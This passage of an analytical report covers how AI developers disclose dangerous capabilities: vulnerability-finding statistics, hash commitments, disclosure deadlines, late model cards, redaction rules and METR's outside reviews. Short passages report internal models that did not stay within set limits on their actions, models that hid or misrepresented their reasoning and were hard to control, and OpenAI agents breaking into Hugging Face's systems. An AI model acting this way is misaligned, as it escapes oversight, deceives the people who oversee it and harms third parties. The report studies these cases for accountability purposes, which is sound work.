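
| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
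| Known to be patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, although that figure includes flaws that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without that review, so a larger share of those may be mistaken.

Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws. If the other 4,458 were all real and each had the hypothetical 50% yearly chance of rediscovery, other people would find about 700 of them within 90 days. Thousands more possible flaws were still unchecked. The security company VulnCheck, which analysed an earlier backlog of more than 21,000, expected other researchers to find many of the same flaws with AI and worried that attackers would too.

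### How a hash proves earlier possession

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published 15 hashes, which are short strings of characters that a standard formula computes from documents. The same document always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover a document from its hash.

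The method works as follows:

1. Anthropic writes a report on a flaw and computes the report's hash.
2. It publishes the hash and keeps the report private.
3. Once the maker has patched the flaw, or the deadline has passed, Anthropic publishes the report.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of that report and compare it with the one published earlier. If they match, Anthropic had exactly the same report when it published the hash.

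To cheat, Anthropic would have to prepare two different documents with the same hash. The hashes in the April post are 224 bits long, so finding such a pair by trial and error would take around 2¹¹² attempts (about 5 followed by 33 zeros), which is more than any computer could make.

A hash proves much less before the file is public. Carlini and colleagues point out that the hashed files could be empty. Even after a file is public, a matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was real or that an AI model found it. Outsiders have to test the flaw themselves or rely on the software's maker.

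A dishonest company could also publish hashes of many doubtful claims and reveal only the ones that turned out well. Anthropic's public ledger, which contained 7,349 hashes in November, provides some protection against this. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash and marks withdrawn findings as withdrawn, so readers can see how many commitments it abandoned. The ledger's commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date a hash first appeared. Proving the timing would therefore require an independently saved copy of the page.

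Developers could use hashes for other capability results too. Before a biology test, a developer could publish a hash of its test plan, including the score that would count as crossing the threshold, and reveal the plan after the test. Readers would then know that it hadn't moved the threshold to suit the result. Developers would need to add random text to very short documents. Otherwise, anyone could hash "crossed" and "not crossed" and see which one matched the published hash.

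### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced that they would give makers less time to fix vulnerabilities before disclosure. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* set out the new rules.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
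| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 more if the maker patched the flaw in time | 90 days whether or not there is a patch, then 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others |

Anthropic keeps its separate seven-day target for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It may also give a maker that is close to a fix another 14 days.

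Both organisations think AI has made long delays more dangerous. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic says its old policy assumed that "independent rediscovery of the same bug was unlikely", and that this is no longer true. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

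Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about how soon to publish full technical details after a patch is released. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days so that people can install the patch. Project Zero has dropped this delay because it says attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. That is probably true of skilled attackers, but others may need published instructions, and a 30-day delay could still hinder them.

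Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about severity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Project Zero argues that a flaw's severity affects only the damage it can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. Expected harm depends on both, so there is good reason to fix severe flaws first. But publishing a severe flaw before there is a patch also does more harm, so Anthropic's shorter deadline for severe flaws makes sense only if makers can usually meet it.

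Software makers may not be able to fix flaws within a shorter deadline. Some told Project Zero that an immediate change would expose unfixed flaws, or push them to fix the flaws it reported ahead of more serious ones. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic's experience partly supports this concern. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company was giving maintainers an extra 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline.

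A deadline can make a negligent company act, but it doesn't help volunteers who lack the time to fix bugs. Anthropic tries to help them by including a proposed patch where it can and agreeing on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports. This help may benefit users more than the new deadline does.

### Cards that came late or tested another version

A developer can warn the public about a model's capabilities while preparing to release it. In 2025, two companies gave such warnings only after the public could use their models.

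Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental. That label made little difference to safety, because people outside the company could already use the model.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks later, and gives no reason for the timing. The results were significant. Without safeguards, the two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71% on the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the expert average. xAI called the model's biology abilities its "area of highest concern" and said it had installed filters against help with biological weapons. But it didn't give the date when it installed them, so readers can't tell from the card whether the filters were there at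 launch.

A large developer that repeated either delay in California today would probably break the state's law.

A system card can also be published on time but describe an earlier version of the model than the one released. OpenAI published a system card alongside o1 in December 2024, and some readers noticed that o1 seemed to perform worse than the earlier o1-preview. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon explained that the company had run its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through development. The released model followed instructions better than that checkpoint.

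In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a system card meant to show a model is safe should report tests of that model. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released version and got no substantive answer within two days. OpenAI had rated o1 "low" for cyber risk, but a low rating for a weaker checkpoint is poor evidence about a stronger final model. Testing a weaker checkpoint is worse than testing a stronger one, which would have erred on the side of caution.

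Roon argued that models were improving so quickly that the company had to write more cards, and that these tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. Fully testing the final version is difficult because a model may keep changing until just before launch, and good tests take weeks. A developer could run the full set on an early version, repeat a few of the most informative tests on the final one, and report any difference. It could at least state which version it tested.

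### The warnings about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed much more before it released GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On 7 August it warned that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical level of cyber ability. Reuters reported that the company had also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level. On 3 September it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and published the system card.

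| Model | First release | Disclosure of dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | At release, but for an earlier checkpoint |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Warning on 7 August, decision on 1 September, card on 3 September |

The public had 27 days' notice that Astra might be dangerous, but only two days' notice that OpenAI had decided it was. If OpenAI had waited until it was certain, software makers would have had almost no time to prepare. The warning contained no technical details, so it gave attackers little beyond a reason to try to steal the model. It could have turned out to be a false alarm, but OpenAI had described the danger only as a possibility.

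Such a warning works best if a company gives it every time, since readers will otherwise draw conclusions from its absence.

### Models that stay inside the company

The public may learn even less about a model that its developer never releases. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the release. Reuters relayed that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits people had set on its actions. The detailed results may stay private, since OpenAI promises to publish such results only for major deployments.

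On 24 November, Mills (2026) gave a broader account in *AI employees sound alarm*, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had reportedly been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control, and some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

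An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither reply included test results.

The sources' claims are hard to assess because the sources are anonymous, and readers don't know which tests they had seen or how representative their views are. Many of their fears also concern whether people can control the models, rather than whether the models would help somebody misuse biology or hack a company. Still, more than two dozen people spoke, and neither company denied the main claim in its quoted reply.

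Some good news about unreleased models has been public. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, using an unreleased version of Claude, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Commercial secrecy therefore can't fully explain why the public hears so little about these models' dangerous abilities. A company willing to announce that an internal model can do remarkable mathematics could also announce whether the model has crossed any of the company's capability thresholds.

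California receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use, so its officials may know more than the public. A short public statement would still be useful to other governments and to people who maintain software. The Mythos Preview card shows that a developer can publish a long account of a model it isn't releasing. The main drawbacks of a statement are that thieves would learn which company to target and competitors would learn how far ahead it is, but announcing a mathematical breakthrough has much the same effect.

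### Is "too dangerous to release" just publicity?

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises it, a charge critics made about GPT-2 in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares that case with Mythos Preview. Outsiders can check much more of the evidence for Mythos Preview than they could for GPT-2.

Anthropic had something to gain, since it won attention for the model and brought some of the world's largest technology companies into Project Glasswing, where they would pay for access once their free credits ran out. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, also objects that the headline claim of thousands of flaws isn't in the system card. According to the blog, the card's cyber section has no count or list of unknown flaws and no false-positive rate. The claim came from the launch announcement and the technical post.

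Readers could reasonably have expected those figures in the card, though they couldn't have checked most of them in April, when very few flaws had patches. Some of the missing information has since appeared. By November, outside firms had confirmed thousands of findings, and the dashboard listed public security advisories for well-known programs such as OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. Maintainers are unlikely to patch flaws that aren't real. But the dashboard combines findings from several Claude models, so it doesn't show how many of these flaws Mythos Preview found.

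The best independent evidence about Mythos Preview itself comes from AISI's simulated attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. According to The Decoder, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, told an interviewer that AI-generated security reports had been laughably poor until they suddenly improved about a month earlier. This suggests a wider change that Anthropic didn't invent, though it doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview was than its rivals.

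The claim that the model was unusually good at hacking has strong support. Whether it was too dangerous to release is harder to judge, because that depends on how well safeguards would have worked and how soon attackers would have had something similar. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6, which anyone could already use, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. The case for holding back Mythos Preview therefore depends mostly on its ability to turn flaws into working attacks. The evidence for that ability comes from the Firefox test, which Anthropic ran itself, and AISI's simulations.

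Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called the restricted launch, in many respects, "exactly the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers have long urged". Anthropic has since widened access to later models. In August it put the successor, Claude Mythos 5, into a security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), and in October it let qualifying security professionals apply for three levels of access. These steps are consistent with wanting to give defenders a head start, wanting to build demand for an expensive product, or both.

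The public can't yet test the claims about the unreleased models of November 2026 the way it can test those about Mythos Preview, because there are no patched flaws to inspect and no published results from an outside tester. If either company later cites those models' dangers as proof of how advanced it is, people should ask it for the same kind of evidence.

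## Redactions and outside checks on them

Developers usually remove some of the evidence before publishing a report on a dangerous model. Readers can't see what is missing, so their trust in the rest has to depend on the rules for removing text and on whether an outsider has read the full version. Anthropic has published rules on both for its Risk Reports, and METR has tested how outside review works in practice.

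### Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports

In a Risk Report, Anthropic assesses its public models together. It gives test results, describes its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The company promises a report every three to six months. Its rules are in version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but pointed out that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

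Anthropic has to report on an internal model only if the model poses much greater risks than earlier ones, either by acting against people's intentions or by automating research. Anthropic could therefore leave out an internal model with dangerous biological abilities, though it may include one voluntarily.

Anthropic aims to keep redactions to a minimum. It may remove text to meet legal or contractual duties, or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and it says this list is incomplete. It discloses that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly, but warns that many explanations will be very general. Public safety is an easy reason to accept for redacting a working jailbreak, but intellectual property is harder to judge because it includes "other confidential business information", which might cover an embarrassing test result.

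The policy doesn't specify who approves individual redactions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report as a whole. At least 200 employees get the full text and can object if the public version leaves out too much. It would be hard to mislead that many people who know the work, but any who objected would be criticising their own employer.

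Anthropic has to get an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that a public reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body) decides whether the redactions are that extensive.

The first condition leaves a large gap for biology. If a model reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, and Anthropic redacted nearly all the evidence, the policy wouldn't require an outside review unless the model could also automate AI research. The Trust can request a review anyway, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August 2026 report. He thought it should at least do so next time.

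In a full review, Anthropic removes only what it must to obey the law or keep its legal rights. It can't withhold a passage from reviewers just because the passage is sensitive or might leak. Several reviewers can divide the report between them, as long as at least one of them reads each section. They judge the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. For the redactions, they consider what kind of material is missing, whether the stated reasons are convincing, whether the company has balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any missing passage matters to a point on which they disagree with Anthropic. They can't reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

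Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Version | Relevant change | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Revised the threshold for automated AI research | Changes which models can make an outside review compulsory |
| 3.2, 29 April | Let the Trust request reviews and approve the choice of reviewers | A body outside management can start a review |
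| 3.3, 26 May | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | "Not reached" may mean something different before and after May |
| 3.4, 8 July | Required Anthropic to disclose that redactions exist | Readers can see that text is missing; Anthropic says its previous report already met this standard |
| 3.4, 8 July | Guaranteed the full report to 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Fewer people may be able to notice a misleading redaction |
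| 3.4, 8 July | Let a report describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication | A report can be a month out of date when it appears |

Anthropic used the full 30 days for its next report, which covers the company as of 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the publication date as 14 August. A model released between those dates could be on sale but missing from the report, although Anthropic promises a separate analysis of any public model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

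### METR's review of the February report

In May 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In that section Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The section isn't about weapons, but the review shows what an outsider can find by comparing a public claim with private evidence.

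Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. METR also used private material from an earlier review, and Anthropic answered further questions in writing.

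The most reassuring answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even 16 such answers couldn't show that the risk was very low. Employees also read that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and its most important table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

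Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which a public reader could hardly have found out. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

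METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people still chose the overall direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify using AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology.

METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the claim, because its own tests and months of public use had produced no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in an important field.

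METR wrote two versions of the review. In the updated one, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey result and add the missing word "modest" to its description of the improvements. METR therefore dropped one significant issue and one minor one, and no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence. Its overall verdict didn't change. METR recommends reading the original, which assesses the report as Anthropic wrote it. This is good advice because the summary of the updated version mentions the survey correction only in a footnote.

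### Evidence that was never in the report

Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in this section. But the section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic summarised without publishing, including the survey, internal tests and monitoring results. METR says it didn't review whether leaving this material out was appropriate. It also didn't review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

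Anthropic's rule on redactions has the same gap as California's, because a company doesn't have to mark evidence as redacted if it never put that evidence in the report. Outside reviewers can fill this gap if they are asked what else a reader would need, but the February review shows they may not consider this part of their job.

METR had examined redactions more directly in two earlier reviews. For a pilot report on sabotage by AI models, METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions and found that the stated reasons justified the redactions on balance. For a later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received the unredacted text and addressed the public version's redactions in its review.

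An outsider also can't find a problem that the company hasn't noticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but an unredacted copy of the February report wouldn't have revealed the gap.

### Four safeguards against misleading redactions

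Suppose a developer reports that an uplift study found no significant difference between novices with and without its model, but redacts the number of participants. The study had 12, six in each group. That is far too few. Even if five of the six with the model had succeeded and only two of the six without it, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant (one-sided P ≈ 0.12).

If the developer marks the redaction, readers know that a figure is missing and can ask about it. If it must also give a reason and writes "commercially sensitive", readers may doubt the reason, but they still can't tell how large the study was.

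If a redacted figure affects a study's conclusion, an outside reviewer could say so without revealing the figure, and readers would know not to rely on the study. This is the most informative of the safeguards, but it requires a competent reviewer and a developer who can't block the statement. If three out of ten reviews were critical and the developer blocked two of those three, the public would see eight reviews, one of them critical.

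These safeguards create a small risk. An attacker can infer from a marked redaction that the developer had something to hide, and a reviewer who calls the passage important gives the attacker another clue. The reviewer can reduce this risk by making one statement about the redactions as a whole. A developer could also publish a hash of the full report, to prove later that it hadn't changed the missing passages.

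A dishonest developer could mark every redaction, give a reason for each and still mislead people. The other two safeguards deserve more weight because the developer doesn't control what the reviewer concludes.

### From no disclosure to a detailed report

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access to a company's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, September 2026) describes four levels of public disclosure after such an assessment.

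| Level | What the public learns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that the assessment took place |
| A statement | The company, the purpose and the dates |
| A summary | The main findings, the evaluators' access, the limitations and the recommendations |
| A detailed report | All of that, plus the methods, supporting evidence and unresolved questions |

Merely stating that a company took part in an outside evaluation could do more harm than good if people took this as proof that its practices were adequate. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for redactions. It could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then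 publish which recommendations it planned to follow and when, and why it had rejected the others.

They also discuss an exit clause, under which a developer could block the findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the findings the public most needs. Their final recommendations don't include the clause. Still, it is better than a secret veto, because people would notice that a report had never appeared.

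The METR review published in May had a similar arrangement. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR could tell people throughout that it was carrying out a review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

The terms for other recent outside reports were mixed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated and published a detailed report that explained the significance of its redactions. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers let METR publish without their approval, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the report doesn't mark every place where supporting context is missing.

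### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing access to the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits them to much less.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started work with this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information, such as customer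 data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

METR can also describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The new terms clearly improve on those of the May review.

| Safeguard | METR's review of May 2026 | METR's embedded team |
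|---|---|---|
| Marking redactions | METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something | METR can describe what kind of material is missing |
| Giving a reason | No redactions to explain | Each removal has to fit an agreed category |
| An outsider's judgement | METR didn't assess whether leaving out the private evidence was appropriate | METR can say publicly that a redaction is unjustified |
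| No veto | Anthropic had a veto but didn't use it | Anthropic has no veto |

These terms don't extend to every evaluator Anthropic works with. UA.News describes three levels of evaluator, and METR is so far the only one at the top level. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without permission. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

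This matters a great deal for biological results because METR, the evaluator with the most freedom to publish, said in its May review that it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. SecureBio, the biology specialist, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic could fix this by moving SecureBio up a level or letting METR bring in biologists.

OpenAI has made some progress too. METR's *Updates* page lists a 22 October report on a three-week engagement at OpenAI by one METR employee and one Redwood employee. This access was useful but temporary. OpenAI has also published principles for outside assessments, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) links to. Apollo, itself an evaluator, warns that the pledges may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

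### Dependence, delay and confidentiality

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal powers, while METR has access because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator that expects to need access again next year has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

METR has some protection against this. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no single developer seems able to threaten its survival. Its May review is further evidence of independence, since METR published a critical verdict while Anthropic still had a veto. But we can't know what METR would have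 written if it had needed nothing more from Anthropic.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed, and having colleagues outside the embedded team review its findings. Such a review may be difficult at Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects, can't see the embedded team's work.

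The team may also be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, which would leave some things unread. He seems right about a full audit, but six people could still check whether the redactions in a report as long as the August one, which ran to 186 pages, affect its conclusions.

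Reviews have also been slow. METR began its official review of the February section on 6 March and published it on 8 May, nine weeks later. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. METR's reviews of two sections of the August report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days after the report. In its formal process, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, though these reviews may not have been part of that process.

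Even an outside review finished on time would usually come too late to affect the company's decision. Under the policy, management normally approves a report before the board and the Trust receive it, and reviewers get it within a week of when they do. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. An embedded team should help, because it can raise a problem while the company is still writing the report.

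Confidentiality agreements will always limit what reviewers can show. METR could publish its criticisms of the survey, but readers have to take METR's word that the private evidence about monitoring matched Anthropic's summary. Confidentiality does the most harm when a serious finding falls into a category that the company can redact. Charnock and colleagues therefore want agreements to preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights. They also propose that evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government.
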